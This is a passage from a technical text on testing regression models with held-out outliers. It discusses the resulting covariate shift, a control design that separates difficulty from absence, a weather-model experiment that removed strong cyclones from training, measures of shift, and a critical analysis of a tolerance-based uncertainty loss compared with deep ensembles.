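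Nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance add no randomness to the split, but an isolation forest adds a little, because a different random seed will swap some rows near the cut-off. In the ADBench comparison by Szalai and Horváth, the isolation forest's AUC varied across seeds with a standard deviation of about 2% of its mean.

More trees reduce this variation. Zheng and colleagues prove that the mean path length converges to its expected value as the number of trees grows, and in their experiments the error fell quickly between 100 and 1,000 trees. Their guarantee is too loose for choosing the number of trees. For 256 rows, it requires about 121,000 trees for 95% confidence that the mean is within one cut of its expected value, but far fewer are enough in practice. If a row's path length varies between trees with a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error is 0.25 cuts with 100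 trees and 0.08 with 1,000. A forest of 1,000 trees takes little compute on Concrete, so the ranking need not depend much on the seed. It is still worth running five seeds to check that the conclusions hold.

Most of the uncertainty in an outlier-split score has other causes, and no single method of repetition captures all of them:

- Training the same model from several random starts shows the variation due to training. The scramjet researchers used three seeds, and their held-out pressure error of 3.13% came with a spread of only 0.04 percentage points.
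- Redrawing the random division of the 927 inliers, and retraining each time, also varies the training rows. The 103 held-out rows stay the same.
- Bootstrapping the held-out rows means drawing 103 of them with replacement, recomputing the score, and repeating this a thousand times or so. It shows how much the score depends on a few rows.
- Subsampling the dataset before scoring varies nearly everything. Dropping a random fifth of Concrete leaves 824 rows, of which the procedure holds out 82. Any two runs share most of their rows, so the spread is still too small as an estimate for independent datasets.

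On a test set this small, the bootstrap may well give the widest interval, because one badly predicted row can contribute a large share of the NLL. A standard error over twenty retrainings can be small, but it doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of test rows, since all twenty used the same 103. To compare two models, the tester should compute the difference in NLL for each held-out row and bootstrap those differences. This largely cancels the effect of rows that are hard for both models.

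Testing several held-out fractions is another useful check, but the tests aren't independent. The top 5% is part of the top 10%, which is part of the top 20%. If one method wins at all three fractions, the choice of cut-off didn't produce the result, but the result could still depend on the choice of detector or dataset.

### What to report

A reader who wants to repeat the test needs the saved indices more than anything else, because the same settings can give a slightly different ranking in another version of the software. Judging the result takes more than that:

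- the kind of unfamiliar input that the test is meant to represent;
- the rows removed as duplicates or errors, with reasons;
- the columns scored, and how the tester encoded and scaled them;
- the detector and all its settings (for an isolation forest, the number of trees, subsample size and seed);
- the held-out fraction and the reason for choosing it;
- the number of rows in each of the four sets;
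- the data used for tuning and for fitting the model's scaling;
- scores on both test sets from the same trained models, with a statement of the kind of variation that the error bars cover;
- the overlap with a second detector's ranking.

The scramjet researchers also plotted the anomaly scores of each set, and found the held-out engines at the periphery and the other three sets overlapping in the interior. This confirms that the code split the data as intended, but not that the held-out engines are unusual in any other sense, because the plot uses the same scores that selected them.

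Some testers will have to document much of this anyway. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue for AI developers and auditors, published by the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany. It requires a detailed justification of the training and test data in light of the inputs expected in operation. The documentation must cover whether the two sets follow the same distribution or deviate significantly, and describe the measures taken to prevent overlap between them. A developer who uses an outlier split creates the deviation deliberately, and so has to explain why it resembles something the system will meet.

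The catalogue also asks developers to search for corner cases, which include inputs so rare that a random sample would probably miss them, even though the system should process them correctly. It distinguishes these from inputs well outside the intended field of use, which the system should detect and intercept. An anomaly score doesn't make this distinction. The 103 held-out mixes may include some that a builder could legitimately order and others that no specification would allow, and a single average NLL combines both groups. Someone who knows concrete should sort the mixes before the test, so that success means an accurate prediction for those that builders might order and a warning for the rest.

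## What shift the removal creates and how to measure it

An outlier split turns one distribution into two. Let $A$ be the set of inputs with anomaly scores above the cut-off, and let $\alpha$ be the held-out fraction. The inputs in the full dataset follow a mixture of inliers and outliers,

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x),$$

and holding out the outliers truncates the training distribution:

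$$p_{\text{in}}(x)=\begin{cases}p(x)/(1-\alpha) & \text{if } x\notin A,\\ 0 & \text{if } x\in A.\end{cases}$$

With 10% held out, the training density is zero inside $A$ and about 11% higher than before everywhere else.

If the detector scores only features, the split doesn't change how the target depends on the input. The value of $x$ determines whether a row lies in $A$, so $p(y\mid x, x\in A)=p(y\mid x)$, and the split creates a pure covariate shift. The scramjet dataset is an especially clear example because the detector scores only design parameters and one deterministic flow solver computes every target. An engine's parameters therefore determine its target whether or not the engine is held out.

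Holding out anomalous examples can create conditional shift, a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and the target, if the detector scores a column that the model doesn't receive. Suppose a tester includes curing temperature when ranking concrete mixes by how anomalous they are, then drops it before training. Many held-out mixes will have cured at unusual temperatures, so the same recipe will tend to have a different strength in the test set than in the training set. To avoid this, the detector should score only the model's inputs or quantities computed from them.

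### No overlap, so no reweighting

Under milder covariate shifts, a tester can estimate the error on new inputs by reweighting the old ones:

$$E_{\text{out}}[\ell]=E_{\text{in}}[w(x)\,\ell],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The weight $w(x)$ is large for training rows that resemble the new inputs. After an outlier split, every training row has a weight of zero, and inside $A$ the ratio divides by zero. No reweighting of the inliers can stand in for the held-out rows. (Weighted conformal prediction, which adjusts prediction intervals with the same ratio, runs into the same problem.)

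Methods for explaining a drop in performance also need the training and target distributions to overlap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop into three parts: more of the hard examples already present in training, a changed relationship between inputs and outputs, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. In one of their examples, a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict employment has an accuracy of 70% in that state and 61% in Maryland. The method compares the two states through a shared distribution with density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the training and target densities. For an outlier split, $pq$ is zero everywhere, so there is no shared distribution. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also assumes overlap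 and suggests restricting the analysis to the common support when that assumption fails, but the common support of an outlier split is empty.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a simpler formula with just two terms, one for covariate shift and one for a change in the outcome given the features. When rows are held out based only on their features, the second term is zero, so the formula correctly attributes the entire rise in error to covariate shift. But it doesn't show whether the held-out rows are hard to predict or merely missing from training.

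Held-out examples can be separate from the training examples and still lie close to them. If $x$ is standard normal and the split holds out the 10% of values with the largest $|x|$, the cut is at $|x| = 1.645$. Half of the held-out values have $|x|$ below 1.96, and about a fifth lie within 0.1 of the cut.

### How much of the error comes from the removal

The same split gives a small example that allows exact calculation. Truncation reduces the variance of $x$ in the training set from 1 to

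$$1-\frac{2c\,\varphi(c)}{1-\alpha}=1-\frac{2\times1.645\times0.103}{0.9}\approx0.62,$$

where $c$ is the cut and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

Let the target be $y=x^2$, without noise, and fit a straight line by least squares. By symmetry the best line is flat, so the model predicts one constant $a$, the mean target in its training data. Its mean squared error on the outliers is

$$3.06+(a-4.39)^2,$$

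where 4.39 and 3.06 are the mean and variance of the outliers' targets. The table shows what happens as the training data change, with enough data in each case to ignore sampling error.

| Share of outliers in training | Fitted constant | Error on inliers | Error on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (outlier split) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 17.3 |
| 10% (full distribution) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 2.51 | 4.01 | 6.6 |
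| 100% | 4.39 | 14.7 | 3.1 |

The error rises from 0.46 to 17.3 on the outlier split, mostly because the tail is hard to fit. A line fitted to the full distribution, outliers included, still has an error of 14.6 on the outliers, so about 14.1 of the total rise of 16.8 comes from the difficulty of the tail and only 2.7 from its absence in training. Without this comparison, someone who runs only the outlier split may well conclude that the model fails because it has never met such inputs.

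Difficulty here depends on both the model and the data. The targets contain no noise, and a parabola would have zero error in every cell of the table. The straight line does badly in the tail because it can't fit the curve.

On the same data and split, a nearest-neighbour predictor, which copies the target of the closest training example, leads to the opposite diagnosis from the line when it has unlimited data. Trained on inliers, it is perfect up to the cut and predicts $1.645^2=2.71$ for everything beyond it, which gives an error of 5.9 on the outliers. Trained on the full distribution, it has zero error on them, so the whole increase comes from their absence from the training data. The outlier split alone can't distinguish the two cases.

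### A control that separates difficulty from absence

Telling them apart takes a second model, trained on the same number of rows but with some outliers included, and tested on outliers it hasn't seen. For Concrete, where the main model trains on 741 inliers, the tester can divide the 103 held-out mixes at random into five groups of 20 or 21. For each group, a control model trains on the other 82 or 83 outliers and enough inliers to make up 741 rows. After five rounds every outlier has a prediction from a control model that never saw it, and the rise in error splits in two:

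$$e^{\text{out}}_{\text{main}}-e^{\text{in}}_{\text{main}}=\underbrace{\left(e^{\text{out}}_{\text{control}}-e^{\text{in}}_{\text{main}}\right)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\left(e^{\text{out}}_{\text{main}}-e^{\text{out}}_{\text{control}}\right)}_{\text{absence}}.$$

All models should have the same settings, or the second term will include the effect of tuning. If tenfold cross-validation has already been run on the whole dataset, averaging its errors over only the 103 outliers gives nearly the same control. Its training sets have 927 rows, so a strict comparison requires subsampling them to 741 rows.

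*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, calls this design mixed-to-test. It also includes a test-to-test design, in which the comparison model trains only on data from the test distribution. Both designs evaluate the two models on the same test set. A third design, train-to-train, compares one model's errors on ordinary and shifted test data. This comparison is reliable only if the two test sets are about equally difficult, and there is no reason to expect that with an outlier split.

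The comparison of 2.14% with 3.13% pressure error in the scramjet experiments is of the train-to-train kind, so the extra 0.99 points could come from either source. In the same experiments, the error of a second deterministic network rose from 2.84% to 4.01%, and that of a generative model trained by flow matching rose from 8.51% to 9.89%. *A fully GPU-based workflow for building physics emulators of hypersonic flows* credits flow matching with the smallest gap between ordinary and anomalous engines. This is true as a percentage of the ordinary error, where its gap is 16%, compared with 46% and 41% for the deterministic networks. In percentage points, its gap is the largest of the three, at 1.38, though its results also varied by more than a point between seeds. A model with a high error everywhere can easily have a small relative gap, so a control is needed to show whether flow matching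 generalizes better to unfamiliar designs.

The measured effect of absence also depends on the share of outliers in the control. In the table above, absence accounts for 2.7 points of error if the control's training data have 10% outliers, but 10.7 if they have 50%. The 10% control measures how much worse the line fits because the tester removed the outliers, and the 50% control measures how much it could improve if somebody collected many more of them. The natural share is the better default, and the tester should report it either way.

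A harder problem is that outliers differ from one another. If one mix contains an ingredient that no other row has, training on the other 102 outliers won't help much in predicting it. The control model will predict it badly too, and the calculation will attribute the error to the mix being inherently hard to predict, when the real cause is a lack of similar training examples. The control works best when anomalies come in groups, such as a few dozen mixes with the same unusual additive.

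### Removing strong cyclones from a weather model

Strong tropical cyclones are such a family. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when an AI weather model trains without them. The model, FourCastNet, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding its output back in. It trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2015. The measure of a storm's strength was air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. There were five training sets:

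- Full contained every sample.
- noTC left out every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This roughly removes storms of Category 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data.
- Rand was the same size as noTC, with the same mix of seasons, but kept all the strong storms and lost other samples at random.
- noWP and noNA left out strong storms only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

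Sun and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts on each set, which took about a week per network on four high-end GPUs. They then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, each from 51 slightly different starting states.

Rand, the control, forecast the strengthening of the storms about as well as Full, so losing a quarter of the data did no visible harm. The noTC networks did much worse. The storms they forecast stopped deepening soon after reaching 988 hPa and barely got below 980, although the real ones went below 970. They also predicted that storms already strong at the start of a forecast would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from Full and from Rand went below 970 hPa, while every noTC forecast stayed above 980.

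Most of this failure is therefore due to the absence of strong storms from the training data. Some difficulty remains even when they are included, since Full and Rand also made the storms too weak. The results are pressure curves rather than a single error score, so we can't calculate what percentage of the failure comes from each cause. Strong-storm samples made up 25% of Full and 33% of Rand, and the similar forecasts suggest that the exact share mattered little in this range.

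All three versions had similar accuracy on global weather, storm tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

Networks trained on the two regional sets, each without one ocean's strong storms, did far better on that ocean's Category 5 storms than noTC did, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. Without the Western Pacific's strong storms, the forecasts matched Full on 3 of 13 storms there. So the networks could learn from similar storms in other oceans. The deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which stayed in the noTC data, didn't help in the same way because they work by different physics.

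The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme, and Sun and colleagues only speculate that the result carries over to others. One of the 20 storms in the test set also never happened. It appears in ERA5 only because of an error in the underlying weather model, according to the *Supporting Information* of Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025).

Some newer weather models forecast the paths of real cyclones very well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best had better track scores than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. This wasn't a removal experiment, though, and noTC's tracks were also fine.

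### When the selection involves the target

In the cyclone experiment, pressure is both an input and an output of FourCastNet, a complication that a builder of tabular tests can avoid. Because training uses up to two later states as targets, Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two samples before each strong-storm sample. The noTC data therefore exclude a storm at 990 hPa that deepened to 985 six hours later, but include one that stayed at 990. A network trained on these data wrongly learns that storms near 990 hPa hardly ever deepen further. Some of the stalling near 988 hPa may come from this rather than from unfamiliar inputs.

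Selecting on the target changes the relation of target to input among the rows that remain. Let $y=x+\varepsilon$, where $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent and normal with unit variance, so the true slope is 1. Now hold out the 10% of rows with the largest $|y|$, which puts the cut at 2.33. At $x=2$, the average target among the remaining rows is about 1.40 instead of 2, because rows with large positive noise have gone. The fitted slope falls to

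$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{in}}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{in}}(x)}=\frac{0.623}{0.812}\approx0.77.$$

The difference from selection on the feature is stark:

| | Held out by largest $\lvert x\rvert$ | Held out by largest $\lvert y\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope fitted to inliers | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Slope fitted to held-out rows | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Held-out error of the inlier line | 1.00 | 3.63 |
| Held-out error of the true line | 1.00 | 2.70 |

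The variance around the inlier line also falls from 1 to 0.77, so a network that predicts the noise variance will be overconfident even on ordinary inputs.

The last row is the most troubling because selecting on the target makes even a model that has learned the true relation look much worse on the held-out rows. A model with an incorrect slope of 1.63 would beat it. Among rows with a target of 4, the true line predicts 2 on average, and the shortfall grows as the targets get more extreme. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about record-breaking weather. Even an ideal forecast of the mean is expected to underpredict larger records by more, so this pattern isn't evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

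Scoring models only on extremes, instead of on all cases, can reverse their ranking. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with a physics-based one on record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do better when they scored only the extremes that had occurred. That score doesn't penalize false alarms, and for exceedances of a threshold $t$ the best prediction under squared error is $E[Y\mid Y>t]$ rather than the mean. The AI models generally did better under scores that cover all cases but put more weight on the extremes.

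This objection weakens the noTC result less than most. All versions were tested on the same storms, so the selection affected them equally. Full and Rand also did no worse on weak storms, so their advantage didn't come from predicting violent storms everywhere. A tabular test whose scored columns include the target doesn't have these safeguards by default. If the target is only one of nine scored columns, the effect is weaker but still present.

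### Measures of shift and their blind spots

Tohme and colleagues measure the shift in each dataset by the differences in mean and variance between the normalised targets of the test and training sets. These are 0.26 and 0.10 on Yacht, 0.14 and −0.01 on Concrete, and 0.00 and 0.01 on Protein. Both measures describe the targets, but the split selects on features, so a held-out set can be far from the training data in every feature and still have the same average target. The variance difference is also hard to interpret without the training variance. For targets scaled from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.02 is a 25% rise if the training variance was 0.08 and a 50% rise if it was 0.04.

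The simplest input-based measure is the share of test rows with at least one feature outside its training range. This share needs a baseline, because some ordinary rows fall outside too. With 741 training rows, a new row from the same distribution falls outside the range of a given continuous feature with probability $2/742$, or 0.27%, which comes to about 2% over eight independent features. The measure misses gaps inside the range and unusual combinations of ordinary values. Checking a single variable can be very misleading. In the cyclone example, a Category 5 storm's pressure was well within the global range of the noTC data, because that data included storms outside the tropics.

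The distance from each test row to its nearest training row detects gaps in the training data and unusual combinations of feature values. In the standard normal example, with 741 training rows, it averages about 0.42 for the outliers and 0.002 for fresh inliers. The ratio of these averages is more useful than either one alone, since distances between ordinary rows shrink as the dataset grows. Scaling and irrelevant columns affect this distance just as they affect distance-based detectors. If the detector that made the split was based on nearest neighbours, a large distance is only weak confirmation of a shift.

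Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two sets as wholes. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, commonly $k(u,v)=\exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2h^2)$, and asks whether rows resemble others in their own set more than rows in the other set:

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(z,z')]-2E[k(x,z)],$$

where $x,x'$ are independent draws from the training set and $z,z'$ from the test set. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. In theory this kernel detects any difference, but in practice a lot depends on the width $h$. When $h$ is very large, $\text{MMD}^2$ is approximately the squared distance between the two means divided by $h^2$. The inliers and outliers in the normal example both have mean zero, so a wide kernel gives an MMD close to zero for two sets that have no values in common. When $h$ is very small, no row resembles any other and the estimate is mostly noise. The tester should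 report $h$ and compare the result with the MMD for the in-distribution test set. A significance test adds nothing, as the split was designed to make the two sets differ.

The remaining option is to train a classifier to distinguish training rows from held-out rows and measure its AUC on rows it hasn't seen. Cai and colleagues use such a classifier to find the examples that two datasets share. After an outlier split, a good classifier only has to learn the detector's rule, so its AUC will be near 1 whether the held-out rows lie just past the cut or far beyond it. In the normal-distribution example, a linear classifier gets an AUC of 0.5 because the outliers sit symmetrically on both sides. Accuracy is a worse measure than AUC because, with 741 training rows and 103 held-out rows, always guessing "training" is right 88% of the time.

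The classifier is more informative when it uses one feature at a time. If cement content alone gives an AUC of 0.9 and every other feature stays near 0.5, the test mainly measures performance on unusual amounts of cement. The classifier is also a good check on the in-distribution test set, where the AUC should be close to 0.5.

None of these measures predicts how much the error will rise. For example, in the table of slopes, holding out the largest $|x|$ puts every test row outside the training range, but a straight line predicts those rows just as well as before.

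## How the split changes the scores of uncertainty estimates

When a model's error rises on held-out outliers, its NLL can worsen slightly or dramatically, depending on whether its predicted variance also rises. Two models with identical errors can therefore swap ranks when the test changes from a random split to an outlier split. A reversal of this kind appeared in the experiment that introduced the outlier split, but a model can also get the better score on such a test just by being less confident everywhere.

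### A loss that accepts near misses

Tohme, Vanslette and Youcef-Toumi (2021), in *Improving Regression Uncertainty Estimation Under Statistical Change*, an earlier version of their *Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation*, set out to improve on deep ensembles. Each network in a deep ensemble predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimises the NLL of the exact target $y$. The new loss instead asks how much probability the network gives to the whole range from $y-\epsilon$ to $y+\epsilon$:

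$$\ell_\epsilon=-\log\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{y+\epsilon-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\epsilon-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. They call it the BVM loss, after the Bayesian Validation Metric, a general framework for scoring the agreement between a model and data. "Tolerance loss" is easier to remember.

Suppose a network predicts 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the target is 0.52, and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The predicted probability of the range from 0.51 to 0.53 is 0.146, so the loss is 1.92. The ordinary NLL is −2.00, and adding the constant $-\log 2\epsilon = 3.91$, which has no effect on training, also gives 1.92. Apart from this constant, the two losses are nearly the same when the tolerance is much smaller than the predicted standard deviation, and they become equivalent as $\epsilon$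 goes to zero.

### Results on both splits

Tohme and colleagues compared the losses on nine of the ten UCI datasets, leaving out Year. They trained ensembles of five small networks for 40 epochs. They scaled the targets from 0 to 1 and set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.01, which is 1% of the training range. For the outlier split, an isolation forest picked the 10% of rows to hold out. The random-split scores are averages over the usual repeated splits, and the outlier scores come from a single split per dataset. All scores in the table are NLLs.

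| Dataset | Deep ensembles, random | Tolerance loss, random | Deep ensembles, outlier | Tolerance loss, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 1.18 | 1.56 | 3.95 | 1.83 |
| Boston | 2.41 | 2.52 | 4.51 | 3.92 |
| Energy | 1.38 | 1.67 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
| Concrete | 3.06 | 3.18 | 4.12 | 3.84 |
| Wine | 0.94 | 1.01 | 3.15 | 1.47 |
| Kin8nm | −1.20 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| Power plant | 2.79 | 3.07 | 2.82 | 3.18 |
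| Naval | −5.63 | −3.92 | −4.42 | −3.84 |
| Protein | 2.83 | 3.02 | 2.86 | 3.09 |

The tolerance loss does worse than deep ensembles on all nine random splits but better on six of the nine outlier splits. Changes in NLL don't depend on the target's units, so we can average them over datasets. Moving from the random split to the outlier split raises NLL by an average of 1.26 for deep ensembles and 0.44 for the tolerance loss. On Power plant and Protein, neither method gets much worse, so the held-out rows there seem to be hardly more difficult than ordinary ones.

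Tohme and colleagues also tested on Google's share price. They trained on opening prices from 2012 to 2016, with the previous 60 days as features, and predicted January 2017. Deep ensembles had an NLL of 5.23, compared with 5.19 for the tolerance loss at $\epsilon=0.01$ and 5.13 at $\epsilon=0.1$. These differences are small, and a month of consecutive trading days is close to a single observation of how the market can change.

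### How far to trust the reversal

The outlier results have no error bars, and on small datasets a few rows can determine them. Yacht's held-out set has about 31 rows, so the difference of 2.12 in average NLL adds up to about 66. A single row that deep ensembles missed by between eleven and twelve standard deviations would account for all of it. On Wine, the total difference is about 270 over 160 rows, and five or six misses of ten standard deviations would account for that. Training the networks from a different random initialization might remove such misses, or produce them for the other loss.

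Winning on six of nine datasets is also weak evidence, because nine tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads 25% of the time. Tohme and colleagues base their claim on the datasets with a large difference between training and test targets, where they say the tolerance loss always wins. They shade these datasets in the table but don't give a threshold. The results do fit this pattern, since the mean target shifts by at least 0.04 in the six datasets where the tolerance loss wins and by at most 0.01 in the three where it loses. But the six datasets where it wins are also the six smallest. Models overfit more easily on small datasets, and the held-out sets are noisier, so size could explain the results as well as shift does. Repeating the test on 1,000 rows of Power plant would help to separate the two explanations.

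The random-split results are even harder to interpret, because the deep-ensemble scores come from the original paper by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and added adversarial examples, which are training inputs altered slightly to increase the loss. Tohme and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for their own random-split runs, with 360 training steps on Yacht. Since the optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, no weight could change by much more than about 0.1 in total. With the different settings of their outlier runs, the limit rises to about 2.2. The networks in the random-split runs may therefore not have finished training. The Kin8nm result is consistent with this, because the tolerance loss scored slightly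 better on outliers than on a random split, which would be odd if only the test rows had changed.

Even the error bars on the random splits probably don't measure the same thing. For the same MC-dropout results on Boston, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report an RMSE of 2.97 ± 0.85, and Tohme and colleagues report 2.97 ± 0.19. The error bars differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{20}$, as they do for most of the other MC-dropout entries, so one table seems to give standard deviations over twenty splits and the other standard errors. If the deep-ensemble column also gives standard deviations, converting them to standard errors reduces its error bar on Yacht from 0.21 to about 0.05. The two methods would then differ by about two standard errors on Yacht, where the tables show them as tied.

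The outlier results still allow a fair comparison, because Tohme and colleagues trained both methods themselves with the same settings, but they report only NLL. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives examples, in simple and complex models, where the model with the better likelihood has the worse RMSE. In the original deep-ensemble results, deep ensembles also have a better NLL than MC-dropout on Energy (1.38 against 1.99) but a worse RMSE (2.09 against 1.66). Without RMSE or coverage on the outliers, readers can't tell whether the tolerance loss improved the predictions or only the variances.

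### Does a tolerance widen the predictions?

Tohme and colleagues explain the reversal by width. They argue that $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $\epsilon$. The proof, in an appendix, starts by approximating the loss for small $\epsilon$. With $r=y-\mu$ for the error and the constant left out, the approximation is

$$\frac12\log 2\pi\sigma^2+\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{6}\left[\frac{r^2}{\sigma^4}-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

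They then minimise this separately for each training example, with both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ free. The solution is $\mu=y$ and $\sigma=\epsilon/\sqrt3$, so the standard deviation is proportional to the tolerance.

The proof's approximation requires $\epsilon$ to be much smaller than $\sigma$, but at the solution, $\sigma=\epsilon/\sqrt3$, $\epsilon$ is 1.7 times $\sigma$. The exact loss has no minimum there. For a perfect prediction, it equals 0.087 at the solution, falls to 0.0005 when $\sigma$ is half as large, and approaches zero as $\sigma$ does. The proof also assumes that the network predicts every target exactly, which would leave no uncertainty to estimate.

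If the errors aren't zero, the same approximation gives the opposite answer. Setting its derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero for a fixed error $r$ gives, for small $\epsilon$,

$$\sigma^2\approx r^2-\frac{\epsilon^2}{3},$$

which is slightly narrower than the $\sigma^2=r^2$ that ordinary NLL would choose. There is an intuitive reason for this. Averaging the predicted density over a window of $\pm\epsilon$ is the same as adding uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to the prediction. That noise has variance $\epsilon^2/3$, so the network needs to supply that much less variance of its own. With real noise of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, the best $\sigma$ is 0.0497, a reduction of less than 1%.

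The tolerance could still prevent overconfidence in a network that overfits. Suppose the network reproduces a training target perfectly. Under ordinary NLL, each tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ lowers the loss by 2.30, without limit. Under the tolerance loss with $\epsilon=0.01$, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by only 0.38, and further reductions lower it by practically nothing, so there is hardly any pressure to push $\sigma$ below about a third of the tolerance. This would act as a soft lower limit on the variance. It would matter most on small datasets with little noise, where a network can fit many rows almost exactly, and Yacht may well be one of these.

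The tolerance explains the Wine result much less well. The grades in that dataset run from 3 to 8, so the tolerance is about 0.05 of a grade, while the typical error is 0.64. The two losses should then train nearly identical networks, unless the networks fit many rows far better than the average. The gap between 3.15 and 1.47 is therefore hard to explain by the tolerance and could plausibly be due to chance.

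The share-price test is consistent with this explanation. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the tolerance used in all the outlier runs, the prediction intervals were almost the same as those of deep ensembles. They became visibly wider only at $\epsilon=0.1$, where the loss tolerates errors of up to 10% of the price range and so does little to shrink $\sigma$ further. This extra width comes from the chosen tolerance, so it would be about the same whether the coming month was calm or turbulent.

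### Width alone can reverse a ranking

A model that predicts higher uncertainty can score better on an outlier test even if its uncertainty estimates don't distinguish outliers from inliers. For example, suppose a model has an RMSE of 1 on inliers and 3 on outliers, and we make two versions of it with the same predicted means. The narrow version always predicts $\sigma=1$, and the wide version always predicts $\sigma=3$.

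The narrow version has an NLL of 1.42 on inliers and 5.42 on outliers. The wide version has 2.07 and 2.52. On a test set with a share $p$ of outliers, the wide version wins if

$$p>\frac{2.07-1.42}{(2.07-1.42)+(5.42-2.52)}\approx 18\%.$$

So the narrow version scores better on a random split of a dataset with 10% outliers, and the wide version scores much better on the outlier split. The wide version gives the same $\sigma$ to every input, so its $\sigma$ can't be used to identify which predictions to distrust, but a reader who saw only these two results might conclude that it is more robust to unfamiliar inputs.

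An adaptive version predicts 1 on inliers and 3 on outliers, which is how people usually want an uncertainty estimate to behave. Its NLL is 1.42 on inliers and 2.52 on outliers. This ties exactly with the wide version on the outlier test set, but is 0.65 lower on the in-distribution test set. An outlier test set alone can't distinguish a model that is more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs from one that is highly uncertain on all inputs, which is the strongest reason to report results on both test sets for the same trained model.

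Someone who expects half of all inputs to be unusual, and who has no adaptive model, should prefer the wide version to the narrow one. But multiplying every predicted $\sigma$ by a constant is a simpler way to get it than using a new loss. A method should therefore be credited with an advantage on outliers only if it beats a deep ensemble whose standard deviations have been multiplied by a constant, chosen so that the two methods have the same average width on inliers.

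### Coverage, width and the interval score

Coverage on each test set shows whether the predicted standard deviations are too large or too small, which NLL can't. For example, a model that always predicts a constant $\sigma$ equal to its own test RMSE has an NLL of $1.42+\log\text{RMSE}$. For the tolerance loss on the random split of Power plant, the RMSE was 4.18, so this reference NLL is 2.85. The actual NLL was 3.07, which is worse. Standard deviations about 75% too large would produce that score, but so would standard deviations a third too small. The coverage of a 90% interval would show which it was.

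Pooling inliers and outliers before computing coverage can hide the failure. If the model above predicts $\sigma=1.17$ everywhere and its errors are normally distributed, its 90% intervals cover 95% of inliers and 48% of outliers. With 10% outliers in the test set, overall coverage is 90%, which matches the intended level.

The average width of the intervals should be reported alongside their coverage. Average predicted uncertainty is also known as sharpness, and *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) states that sharpness is desirable only when calibration is good too. On an outlier split, the width on inliers matters most, because a model that covers the outliers by widening all its intervals makes them wider than necessary on inliers.

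A single number that combines coverage and width is the interval score. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ that should miss the target with probability $\beta$, it is

$$\text{IS}=(U-L)+\frac{2}{\beta}\max(L-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\beta}\max(y-U,\,0).$$

The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to how far the observed value falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times that distance. Lower scores are better, and reporting the true 5% and 95% quantiles gives the lowest possible score on average. The table gives the scores of the three versions, again with normally distributed errors.

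| Score | Narrow | Wide | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, inliers | 1.42 | 2.07 | 1.42 |
| NLL, outliers | 5.42 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, inliers | 90% | >99.9% | 90% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, outliers | 42% | 90% | 90% |
| Interval width, inliers | 3.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Interval width, outliers | 3.3 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Interval score, inliers | 4.1 | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Interval score, outliers | 25.3 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

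The wide version scores better than the narrow one on the interval score only when outliers exceed about 31% of inputs, compared with 18% on NLL. NLL penalises the square of a miss, while the interval score penalises the miss itself, so a few terrible predictions dominate the interval score less. This is an advantage when only 31 or 103 rows are held out. Which break-even point is correct depends on whether a huge miss is much worse for the user than a moderate one.

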